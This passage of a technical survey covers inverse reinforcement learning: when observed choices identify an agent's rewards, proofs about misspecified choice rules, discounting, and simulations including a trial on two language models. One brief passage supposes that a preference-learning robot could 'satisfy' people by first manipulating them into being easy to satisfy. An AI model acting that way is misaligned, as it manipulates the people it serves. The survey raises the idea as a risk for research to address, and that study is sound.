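The last column shows what happens when the environment changes so that the deli is closed, and Alice knows it. The walk then leads straight back to work, so if she likes lunch, she will probably stay at her desk and have the snack. A robot that has settled on either of the other rows would expect her to walk to the closed deli and might encourage her to go.

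Changing the discount factor causes similar errors. Suppose Alice becomes less patient and $\gamma$ falls to 0.5. She then walks with probability 0.62 if she likes lunch, and still with probability 0.85 if she likes the walk, because that reward is immediate.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1. They show that if even one action in one state has different effects in the new environment, some pairs of reward functions that fit the original behaviour perfectly will be arbitrarily close to 1 apart in the new environment. At least one of such a pair must be about 0.5 or more from the true reward function. The same is true if the discount factor changes even slightly, provided that actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and a learner with a sensible prior would rarely pick such extreme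 reward functions, although the behaviour it observed would not rule them out.

A 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, shows the effect in practice. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a method that tied the learned reward to its original body. A second method separated the reward from a shaping term, and the ant used this reward to learn a new crawling gait.

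The effects of some changes can still be predicted safely. If the deli gives out a coupon that makes lunch worth 1 more to Alice, the probability that she walks rises to 0.93 under all three explanations. Adding the same bonus to each reward function leaves them differing only by potential shaping, and the environment hasn't changed, so they still predict the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite proofs from 2021 and 2026 that important classes of such predictions hold even when the learner can't identify the reward.

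### Several environments, deadlines and anchors

The learner can tell whether Alice likes lunch or the walk by watching her on days when she knows that the deli is closed. She will walk 27% of the time if she likes lunch and at least 85% of the time if she likes the walk. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to a constant.

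The environments have to differ in the right way. A wrong reward function survives if one set of shaping numbers, $\Phi$, explains it in the first environment and another set, $\Psi$, explains it in the second. For every state and action, the two must produce the same change in reward:

$$\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s) = \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[\Psi(s') \mid s,a] - \Psi(s).$$

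*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives this condition and points out that any non-trivial solution leaves at least two reward functions that fit both sets of behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the matching requirement for identifying the reward, which is that in every solution of the equation, $\Phi$ or $\Psi$ is the same in every state.

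Closed days do not quite meet this requirement. They force $\Phi$ to be the same at the deli and at work, which separates the walk from the lunch. But we can still add the same amount to the snack and the walk, because Alice is at her desk only at the start and never chooses whether to return. If, in a third environment, ordering coffee sent her back to her desk, her choices at the deli would reveal how she values being at her desk, and only an overall constant would remain unknown.

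Some environments also reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same features in different layouts. A reward learned in one grid works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail when the learner switches grids. What a grid reveals depends on how the features differ between its possible routes, so the counting argument for lunch menus also applies to routes.

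Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) make the connection between routes and menus explicit in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study the economists' kind of agent with a fixed number of steps to take. If the results of actions aren't random and the agent always starts in the same place, its behaviour reveals how much it prefers any complete route to any other. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means knowing the reward for each step, up to a constant, and it requires routes that combine the steps in enough different ways. Alice has three routes (snack; walk and lunch; walk and coffee) but four rewards, so her choices can't separate the reward for the walk from the reward for what follows it, just as choices can't separate the values of eggplant and a cookie that always come in the same box.

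When actions have random results, even weak identifiability can fail. In Kim and colleagues' example, every action is equally likely to send the agent to any state. One state is worth 10 more than the rest, but no action makes reaching it more likely, so the agent behaves as if all states were worth the same.

A fixed number of steps can help identify an agent's utilities, because potential shaping relies on later rewards to offset a change in earlier ones. If Alice has time for only one action and likes lunch, she has no reason to set off for the deli, and walks with probability 0.27. If she likes the walk itself, she walks with probability 0.85. Cao's result that one number per state remains free applies to agents with no such deadline.

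When no second environment is available, economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state by assumption. Rawat and Rust call this an anchor action and explain that fixing its reward supplies the missing number for each state. They describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues used stopping as the anchor. A reader who gives up on a story is assumed to get a reward of zero from then on, which lets the researchers separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of the next.

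If an anchor is wrong, the inferred utilities can be wrong too, and the learner can't detect the mistake from the data. Suppose the learner correctly assumes that the walk is worth 0 to Alice and that nothing happens at work, but assumes that coffee is worth 0 when it is really worth 1. It will infer that lunch is worth 2 instead of 3, and that the snack is worth 0.1 instead of 1. The model still predicts every ordinary lunchtime perfectly. When the deli is closed, however, it predicts that Alice will walk 48% of the time, but she actually walks 27% of the time.

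## Proofs about a choice rule that is unknown or wrong

Suppose Alice takes a cookie over a slice of cake 88% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the logit rule implies that the cookie is worth 2 more to her than the cake. But the learner has taken for granted that $\alpha$ is positive. If $\alpha = -1$, Alice tends to pick what she likes least, and the same choices imply that the cake is worth 2 more. In the logit rule, the two minus signs cancel:

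$$\frac{e^{(-\alpha)(-U_j)}}{\sum_k e^{(-\alpha)(-U_k)}} = \frac{e^{\alpha U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha U_k}}.$$

New menus cannot help, because the equality holds on every menu. The mistake would be serious, since a helper with the wrong sign would bring Alice her least favourite lunch every day. Suppose the learner's prior treats liking and disliking alike and gives a 99% probability to a positive $\alpha$. That prior keeps the learner from ever being more than 99% sure that Alice prefers cookies, however many lunches it watches.

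### Any goal can explain any behaviour

A learner who doesn't know the choice rule has to infer both what the agent wants and how it turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns wants into actions a "planner". A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi = p(R)$, so it includes all of the agent's skills, habits and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the agent's complete policy and its environment. Any planner and reward function that together produce the policy are then a possible explanation of it.

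Every reward function can explain every policy $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. If we know nothing about the planner, even a complete record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can return whatever the agent does there too.

We can put the same point in Bayesian terms. The likelihood of a reward function is an average over planners:

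$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

This likelihood is undefined without a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

They also ask how badly a robot could serve someone whose reward function it doesn't know. A policy's regret is the difference between its value and the value of the best policy. They use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. The sign flip gives a short proof. Write $V_R^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under $R$. Reversing the rewards reverses the value of every policy, so

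$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \big(\max V_R - V_R^\pi\big) + \big(V_R^\pi - \min V_R\big) = \max V_R - \min V_R.$$

When we add the two regrets, the terms that depend on the robot's own policy cancel, and the sum is the regret of the worst policy for $R$. So at least one of the two regrets must be at least half of that sum.

Suppose a robot must choose between two boxes, one worth 1 to Alice and the other −1, and cannot tell which is which. If it picks a box, it may lose 2 compared with choosing the better box. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 whichever box is better, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. The paper's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", but the theorem guarantees only half the maximum. That is also a worst-case result, and a robot with a good prior would usually do much better.

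### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. A learner could do the same with a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea on three explanations that they build from the policy alone:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Alice |
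|---|---|---|
| Always returns her actual policy | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and is always mistaken |

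Each of these three explanations can be written as a program for the policy plus a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter than that, because running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. All three are therefore among the simplest explanations. By a similar argument, the true explanation has an opposite of about the same length, in which Alice's preferences are the reverse of her real ones and her planner reverses them back.

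These theorems assume a programming language in which simple operations, such as finding a maximum or changing a sign, have short programs. We could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true explanation and all the others are extremely long, and then choosing the simplest explanation would give the true one. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

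Explanations of "about the same length" can still have very different prior probabilities. If changing the signs can change the length by up to 10 bits, the prior could favour either the true explanation or its opposite by as much as 1,024 to 1. The theorem shows that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably give the right sign, but it doesn't show that the two explanations are equally probable.

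The last step of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the explanation people would accept as correct is much longer than the three in the table. They argue that it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate, for wine and for each person. People also disagree about what is rational. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants gave different answers to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to separate preferences from biases and have not found one.

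These are good reasons to think that the right explanation is complicated, but Alice's behaviour is complicated too. Nobody has ruled out that the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour runs her true planner on her true reward function. The explanations in the table, which add a few lines to that program, would then be slightly longer than the true one. Even so, the true explanation would be simpler than its opposite by only the few bits it takes to change the signs.

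A prior that also penalises slow programs has much the same problem. A planner that returns a fixed policy takes no longer to run than the policy itself. For the other two explanations in the table, the proof also assumes that the planner can read the reward function's program. Without that assumption, the planner has to run the policy once for every available action. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but a learner could then explain some of Alice's actions as habits and the rest as things she wants to do for their own sake.

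### What can rule out the wrong explanations

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. The theorems apply to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about rationality that we did not learn by observing behaviour. A programmer could give a learner the same assumptions.

Even a weak assumption can help a lot. Suppose the learner knows that Alice would rather not get an electric shock, and sees that she avoids shocks. Her $\alpha$ must then be positive. If the learner assumes that $\alpha$ has the same sign in all her other choices, such as what to eat for lunch, it also knows the direction of those preferences. It doesn't have to assume that she is especially rational. Her choices can't confirm that the sign stays the same, but few people would doubt it.

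Other cases need more contentious assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative advertising, where a learner that always treats customers as rational will conclude that people who bought a product after a manipulative advert really like it. A robot that used the same reasoning could "satisfy" people by first making them easy to satisfy. To avoid this, the learner needs assumptions about which influences make a choice a poor guide to what someone wants.

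Evidence from inside the agent can also help. In their example, Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only a pair of tens would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Her action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are exact opposites.

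If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is low. We would still need to know what the parts of the algorithm refer to, which is hard to work out in a program someone else wrote and much harder in a brain.

If the learner asks Alice what she wants, her answer is also an action, and for any reward function, some planner could produce it. The learner therefore has to assume that she usually tells the truth and knows what she wants. This is often safer than assuming that she chooses well, although the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

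The learner can also consider fewer planners. The theorems rely on planners that ignore rewards or pursue their opposite. If the learner allows only logit agents with a positive $\alpha$, it excludes both kinds, and the identifiability results of the previous section apply again. It could then add a few specific biases, such as short-sightedness. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that such minimal assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. But the real agent's planner may not be one that the learner considers.

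### Which wrong rules still give the right answer

A learner that assumes the wrong choice rule usually still infers a reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this function is well defined but need not be the agent's own. Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes in the rule are harmless.

Let $f$ be the rule that the learner assumes and $g$ the rule that the agent follows. Each turns a reward function into a policy. An agent with the reward function $R^*$ follows the policy $g(R^*)$, and a learner with unlimited data settles on some $R_H$ that fits this policy:

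$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The learner's rule is robust to the mistake if every $R_H$ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ can produce any policy $g$ produces, and that the learner would get an equivalent answer if $f$ were correct.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, or only that they agree on which policies are best. The choice makes a large difference for the logit rule:

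| Rule the learner assumes | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking | Mistakes that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | A wrong positive value of $\alpha$ | Any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the best actions the most likely |
| Economists' version, in which the agent allows for its own later noise | A wrong noise level | No simple description |
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None |

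These lists are complete, so any mistake missing from the logit row can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose three boxes are worth 3, 2 and 0 to Alice. She takes the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, because when she is distracted she grabs one of those two at random. A logit learner with $\alpha = 1$ infers that the best box is worth 1.1 more than the others, and that the others are worth the same. This identifies her favourite correctly but gives no basis for choosing between the other two if the favourite sells out.

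A learner that assumes the agent always acts optimally has no protection if that assumption is wrong. It takes the agent's actions to be exactly the optimal ones, and if the agent follows any other rule, this inference will be wrong for some reward function.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies a learner that infers the utilities of an agent still finding out which option is best. When the learner was wrong about the agent's initial uncertainty, its error was largest early on and generally shrank as the agent gathered observations. When the learner assumed the wrong distribution for the noise in the agent's choices, it got the wrong answer even though it knew the exact choice probabilities.

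### Wrong discount rates and wrong environments

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three rules in the table is robust to even a tiny mistake in the discount factor or the model of the environment. On their 0-to-1 scale of distance between reward functions, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, and reward functions that far apart have almost nothing in common.

To see how a tiny mistake can do this, return to Alice at her desk, with a snack worth 1 and a walk to a lunch worth 3. Her discount factor is 0.9, but the learner thinks it is 0.91. It could explain her behaviour with a lunch worth 1,003, a coffee worth 1,001 and a walk worth −910.03, since

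$$-910.03 + 0.91 \times 1{,}003 = 2.7,$$

which is the correct long-run value of walking. If a robot later finds out that her discount factor is 0.9 and plans with the inferred rewards, it will value the walk at −7.33 and advise her to stay at her desk.

A wrong model of the environment can have a similar effect. Suppose the learner thinks the deli is open on 90% of days. Rewards of 1,000 for finding it open and −9,000 for finding it closed would then average zero, so the learner can add them without changing what it expects Alice to do. If the deli is really open on 89% of days, these rewards average −100.

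These explanations depend on huge rewards that nearly cancel. In the discount example, the mistake in the value of walking is 0.01 times the inferred reward for lunch. If the learner knows that the reward for any lunch is between −10 and 10, the mistake is at most 0.1, which is too small to change the advice. A learner may therefore find a good approximation even when exact recovery is impossible.

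Such a limit has to apply to both the agent's true reward function and the learner's candidates. Skalse and Abate point out that assumptions about the true reward function alone are not enough, because for each true reward function there is a very different one that the learner might choose. If we restrict both to a smaller set, some of the negative proofs no longer apply. For example, if rewards can't depend on where an action leads, the learner can't add the rewards for open and closed delis. This removes one source of error but does not guarantee that the choice rule is robust.

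Skalse and Abate also consider agents whose behaviour differs slightly, in any way, from the learner's rule. A small difference in policy always leads to a small error in the reward function only if the rule gives very different reward functions very different policies, and no continuous rule does this. With $\alpha = 1$, Alice takes the cookie 50.25% of the time if she values it at 0.01 more than the cake, and 49.75% of the time if she values it at 0.01 less. These preferences are opposites, so they are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale, but a learner would need about 160,000 choices for a frequency of 50.25% to be two standard errors from an even split.

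Whether this matters depends on why Alice's choices are so evenly balanced. If she is nearly indifferent, the wrong dessert is almost as good for her as the right one, although it scores as a complete failure on the scale. But she may have a strong preference and be paying very little attention. Her choices don't show how attentive she is, so the learner can't assume the error is minor.

### When a better model gives a better answer

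Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the assumed rule is from the true one. This divergence is zero when the two rules give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more.

The discouraging result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour, Hong and colleagues can construct a driver who is almost identical to the one the learner assumes, but for whom the learner infers a reward function very far from the true one. The two drivers differ in how likely they are to turn the wheel to the exact angles in the record. Hong and colleagues consider the constructed driver unlikely in practice, since a real person who often turns the wheel 10 degrees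 will also sometimes turn it 10.1.

For the encouraging result, they assume that the record determines a single reward function and that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards by at least some amount $c$ as the reward parameters $\theta$ change. The average squared error then has a limit proportional to the error in the rule:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \theta_{\text{inferred}} - \theta_{\text{true}} \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{(average divergence between the rules)}.$$

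Halving the error in the rule halves this limit. The limit's usefulness depends on $c$. For a choice between two options under the logit rule, the curvature is the Fisher information, which is small when choices are nearly certain. Suppose the true utility gap is 1. The logit rule predicts that the agent will take the better option 73% of the time, but the agent takes it 75% of the time, so the learner infers a gap of 1.10. If utility gaps can't exceed 2, the theorem limits the error in the inferred gap to 0.13. If they can be as large as 5, the limit rises to 0.53. With no maximum gap, $c$ is zero and there is no limit.

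Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to people who are short-sighted or have false beliefs about what their actions do. Both errors are similar to those that Skalse and Abate find so harmful. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits, which excludes the huge, cancelling rewards in Alice's example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption usually fails, and that two reward functions can have similar parameters but rank policies very differently. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the curvature assumption fails.

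*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when an agent behaves as if its reward function were slightly different from its true one, its loss grows with the square of the difference. Halving the difference therefore reduces the loss to a quarter. This result applies when the model assumes the wrong noise level. But it requires the same nearby reward function to explain the agent's behavior in every environment, and many human biases would not meet this requirement.

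### Preferences that reverse with time

The usual discount factor reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1 + kt}.$$

With $k = 1$, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. One step of delay halves the value of an immediate reward but reduces the value of a reward already one step away by only a third.

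Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Suppose Bob gets −1 from joining, −16 from exercising and 30 from the benefits afterwards, and going home is worth 0. Before he joins, the whole plan is worth

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

so he would like to join and exercise. Once he has joined, exercising is worth

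$$-16 + \frac{30}{2} = -1,$$

so he would rather go home. Ordinary exponential discounting never causes such a reversal, and it is the only kind of discounting that never does.

Bob's behavior depends on how he deals with the reversal. If he is resolute, he sticks to his original plan and exercises. If he is naïve, he joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he would go home and doesn't join. A learner who assumed exponential discounting and saw the naïve Bob join and go home might conclude that he enjoys buying memberships.

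Knowing exactly how Bob discounts does not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate define logit versions of all three kinds of agent, and prove that for naïve and sophisticated agents, one number per state remains free, as in potential shaping. For example, these two sets of rewards predict the same behaviour if Bob is naïve, with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$:

| Explanation | Joining | Exercising | Benefits |
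|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to be fit but struggles to wait | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| He likes joining and has no interest in fitness | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Either way, he joins 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time. But suppose a friend wants to help him plan more patiently, with a constant discount factor of 0.95. If he wants to be fit, the best plan is to join and exercise, which is worth 10.9. If he just likes joining, he should join and go home.

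Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps. In these environments, each reward function has an alternative that explains the behaviour equally well but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The only possible exception is when the discount factor gives the next step the same weight as the agent does, which for Bob is 0.5, and even then the ambiguity remains in some environments. They prove this for all three kinds of agent, but they assume that the learner knows the agent's discount function and leave open what happens when the learner gets it wrong.

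In Bob's case, one outside fact is enough to find the answer. Suppose the learner knows that joining is worth −1 to him, because a membership has a price and no value in itself. His behaviour before and after joining then gives two equations for exercising, $e$, and the benefits, $b$:

$$\frac{e}{2} + \frac{b}{3} = 2, \qquad e + \frac{b}{2} = -1.$$

The only solution is $e = -16$ and $b = 30$, so the learner can infer from the reversal how much Bob wants to be fit. But the answer is sensitive to the outside fact. If the learner assumed joining was worth −0.9, it would infer benefits of 28.8, an error 12 times as large as its mistake about joining.

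## Simulations with agents whose utilities are known

The proofs concern unlimited data and worst cases, while simulations can test how well a learner infers utilities from 50 choices, or from an agent with an ordinary human bias. A researcher picks an agent's utilities, simulates choices based on them, gives the learner only the choices, and compares the utilities it infers with the real ones. Statisticians call this parameter recovery.

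Suppose a simulated Alice values a cookie at 1 more than a slice of cake, with $\alpha = 1$. We let her choose 50 times, estimate the gap, and repeat this many times. The estimates will centre roughly on 1 and typically miss it by about 0.32. We can't run this check on the real Alice, because we don't know the true gap, and asking her wouldn't reliably reveal it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that experimenters who were wrong about which biases affect people's behaviour and reports would not discover their mistake.

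A researcher who knows the true utilities can also check whether the learner's answer is good enough to act on. In Bajgar and colleagues' random grids of 64 squares, each learner saw at most 25 actions and then planned with the average of its posterior. The resulting policies were scored under the true rewards, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100. ValueWalk, which samples from the posterior, scored 75.4, and QVIRL, a faster approximation, scored 70.8. AVRIL, the overconfident method, scored −22.2, which is worse than acting at random.

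### Beliefs, utilities and sensitivity from 50 choices

Helzner used parameter recovery to study agents who choose between options with uncertain results. Each option has five features and can lead to one of three outcomes. The agent judges from the features how likely each outcome is, works out the option's expected utility, and chooses by the logit rule. Write $x_r$ for the features of option $r$, $B$ for the weights that turn features into beliefs, $q_{rk}$ for the believed probability of outcome $k$, and $v_k$ for its utility:

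$$q_r = \text{softmax}(B x_r), \qquad \eta_r = \sum_{k=1}^{3} q_{rk} v_k.$$

Here softmax turns scores into probabilities as the logit rule does, with the expected utility $\eta_r$ in place of $U_r$. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, which fixes the scale and leaves only the middle outcome's utility unknown.

Helzner drew each agent's sensitivity from a prior with median 1 and about 90% of its probability between 0.19 and 5.18. The middle utility was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each of the 15 belief weights came from a standard normal distribution. The agents chose from menus of two to five options from a set of 15.

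The learner estimated sensitivity well. Its 90% intervals contained the true value for 45 of 50 simulated agents, the expected number, although it tended to underestimate the sensitivity of the most sensitive agents. It did much worse on beliefs and utilities, with wide intervals that shrank slowly as choices accumulated. Errors in beliefs were correlated with errors in utilities, because a change in what an agent expects can offset the effect on its choices of a change in what it values.

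Choices between lotteries with stated odds make the utilities identifiable if the lotteries are varied enough. To measure how much these choices help in practice, Helzner simulated 100 agents and gave the learner different selections of each agent's choices. One selection had 50 choices with unknown odds, and another replaced 25 of those with choices between lotteries. The replacement narrowed the interval for the utilities by 0.8% (90% range across simulations: 0.6% to 1.2%) and left the typical error in the utilities unchanged.

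We can see why from a single lottery. Suppose the middle outcome is worth 0.7, and the agent can either have it for certain or toss a coin between the best outcome and the worst. This question is close to ideal because it compares the unknown utility directly with 0.5. But with $\alpha = 1$ the agent takes the certain outcome only 55% of the time, and 25 such choices would measure the utility with a standard error of 0.40, which is larger than the prior's standard deviation of 0.29. With $\alpha = 5$, the standard error would be 0.09. Helzner used lotteries that were not designed to measure utilities, and suggests questions like this one as an improvement, but warns that they help less when sensitivity is low.

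Swapping in the lotteries did not clearly improve the estimate of the agent's sensitivity either. The typical error was 8.1% larger, with a range from 22.0% larger to 6.8% smaller. Going from 25 to 50 choices with unknown odds cut the error by 27.1%. These results assume that the agent is equally sensitive whether it knows the odds or has to guess them.

The beliefs are a clear case of weak identification, because the obstacle in this design was the amount of data. Only 10 of the 15 weights affect choices, and the 15 options provide up to 14 independent comparisons. For each of the 20 random sets of weights Helzner checked, those comparisons were enough to determine the 10 relevant weights once the utilities and the sensitivity were known.

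### Why the calibration checks passed

Helzner also checked the method with simulation-based calibration, a standard test. Each run draws an agent from the prior, simulates its choices, samples the posterior, and records where the true value ranks among the samples. If the learner computes the posterior correctly, every rank is equally likely. Over 999 simulated agents, the ranks were consistent with this for sensitivity, beliefs and utilities, even though the learner had inferred little about beliefs or utilities.

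A learner can pass the check and still be very uncertain about the utilities, because the check only tests whether that uncertainty is well calibrated. A learner that ignored the choices and always reported the prior would pass, since the true utilities were drawn from that prior.

Checking one quantity at a time can also miss errors in how quantities are combined. In the sealed box example, Alice's choices fixed only the product of her belief and her utility. A faulty program could find the right range for each but pair high beliefs with high utilities instead of low ones. Each range would pass its own check, but the predictions would be wrong. A check on combinations could catch this fault. However, Helzner notes that no check based on ranks, even on combinations, measures how much the learner has found out. To measure that, we have to compare the width of the posterior with that of the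 prior.

### A trial on two language models

Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two language models from 2024. In one task the model chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other it chose between gambles on urns, some of which had an uncertain mix of balls. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. The question was whether sensitivity falls as temperature rises. The table gives the estimated change in $\alpha$ for each unit of temperature, with 90% intervals:

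| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity on the urns fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. These values are less extreme than they look because, under the prior, the best and worst gambles on a menu typically differ by only about 0.1 in expected utility. A sensitivity of 50 therefore corresponds to a weighted gap of about 5.

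The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the study could reliably detect only a slope steeper than about 36 on the insurance task, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

We can also learn very little from this trial about what the models believe or value. Each option had 32 features, which the researcher extracted from the model's written assessment of it. The insurance task therefore has 64 free belief weights, but its 30 claims provide at most 29 independent comparisons, so the beliefs are not identifiable however many choices the model makes. The sensitivity can't be read as a score for rationality either, because with this learner, a model that dislikes unknown odds would look like one with pessimistic beliefs or one that chooses more noisily.

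### Procrastination and boring work

In Helzner's simulations the learner had the right choice rule. A simulated procrastinator is a simple way to see what happens when it does not. Suppose Alice has nine days to do a tedious task. The work costs her 1 on the day she does it, and finishing is worth 2.5 to her a day later. She discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$ and doesn't foresee her own changes of mind. On the first day, working today and working tomorrow are worth

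$$-1 + \frac{2.5}{2} = 0.25 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2.5}{3} = 0.33,$$

so she puts it off until tomorrow. She makes the same calculation every day until the ninth, when there is no tomorrow left and she does the work.

Now suppose the learner assumes that Alice is noisily optimal, with $\alpha = 5$, no discounting and a tiny penalty for finishing late. If the task were worth more to her than the effort, working today and working tomorrow would be almost equally good, so she would wait about half the time. The probability of six days of waiting would be about 1/64. If finishing were worth nothing to her, she would wait 99.3% of the time, and the probability of six waits would be 0.96. Six days of waiting are therefore about 60 times as likely if finishing is worth nothing to her.

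A fuller simulation, in which the learner also infers how noisy Alice's choices are, gives a similar result. After six days, the learner assigns a very high probability to her not caring enough about the task to do it. When she finishes it on the last day, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, so its average estimate of the task's value ends up little higher than at the start. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring enough.

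The first learner might at least detect something odd on the ninth day, but often there is less to detect. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that this person enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that correctly infers the goal could predict all 100, but only if it also gets the details right.

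Small errors in those details are enough for the wrong explanation to win. Say the first learner gives the boring work a probability of 0.999 each day and the final action a probability of 0.01. The second gives every action a probability of 0.95, because it isn't quite sure how the person plans to reach the goal. The likelihoods are

$$0.999^{99} \times 0.01 = 0.0091 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{100} = 0.0059,$$

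so Bayes's rule favours the learner with the wrong idea of what the person wants. A closer look at how the person works might reveal the goal, since people who study for an exam concentrate on what will be in it. But a researcher who compared only the overall accuracy of the two models would choose the wrong one.

### How much a wrong model hurts

Chan and colleagues tested biases more systematically. They started from the equation for long-run value and changed one part at a time to produce agents that were short-sighted, optimistic, loss-averse, overconfident in their control over chance, and so on. Each of 20 small random worlds had three unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 possible reward functions. The learner observed up to 30 actions, and its score was $-\ln p$, where $p$ was the final probability it assigned to the true reward function, so lower is better. Spreading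 the probability evenly over all 64 functions scores 4.16, and assigning the true one only 1% scores 4.61.

When the learner wrongly assumed a logit agent with a sensitivity of 10, it could do worse than by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. In one grid, for example, a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The learner assumes that the agent knows about both rewards, so it concludes that the bigger one can't be worth much more than the smaller one.

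However, a learner with a correct model of the agent's bias often inferred more than it could have from a perfectly rational agent. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap whatever their preference, so the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, the same as chance. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the probability rose to about 50%.

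In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that used the logit rule. A learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

The following year, Hong and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their theorem limits the error in the inferred reward by the divergence between the assumed choice rule and the true one. For an agent with discount factor $\gamma^*$ and a learner who assumes $\tilde{\gamma}$, they show that this divergence is at most

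$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde{\gamma})(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde{\gamma} - \gamma^*\rvert,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 50. For comparison, the divergence between taking an option 75% of the time and 73% of the time is about 0.001. The guarantee is therefore far too loose to rely on, and the simulations are the better evidence.

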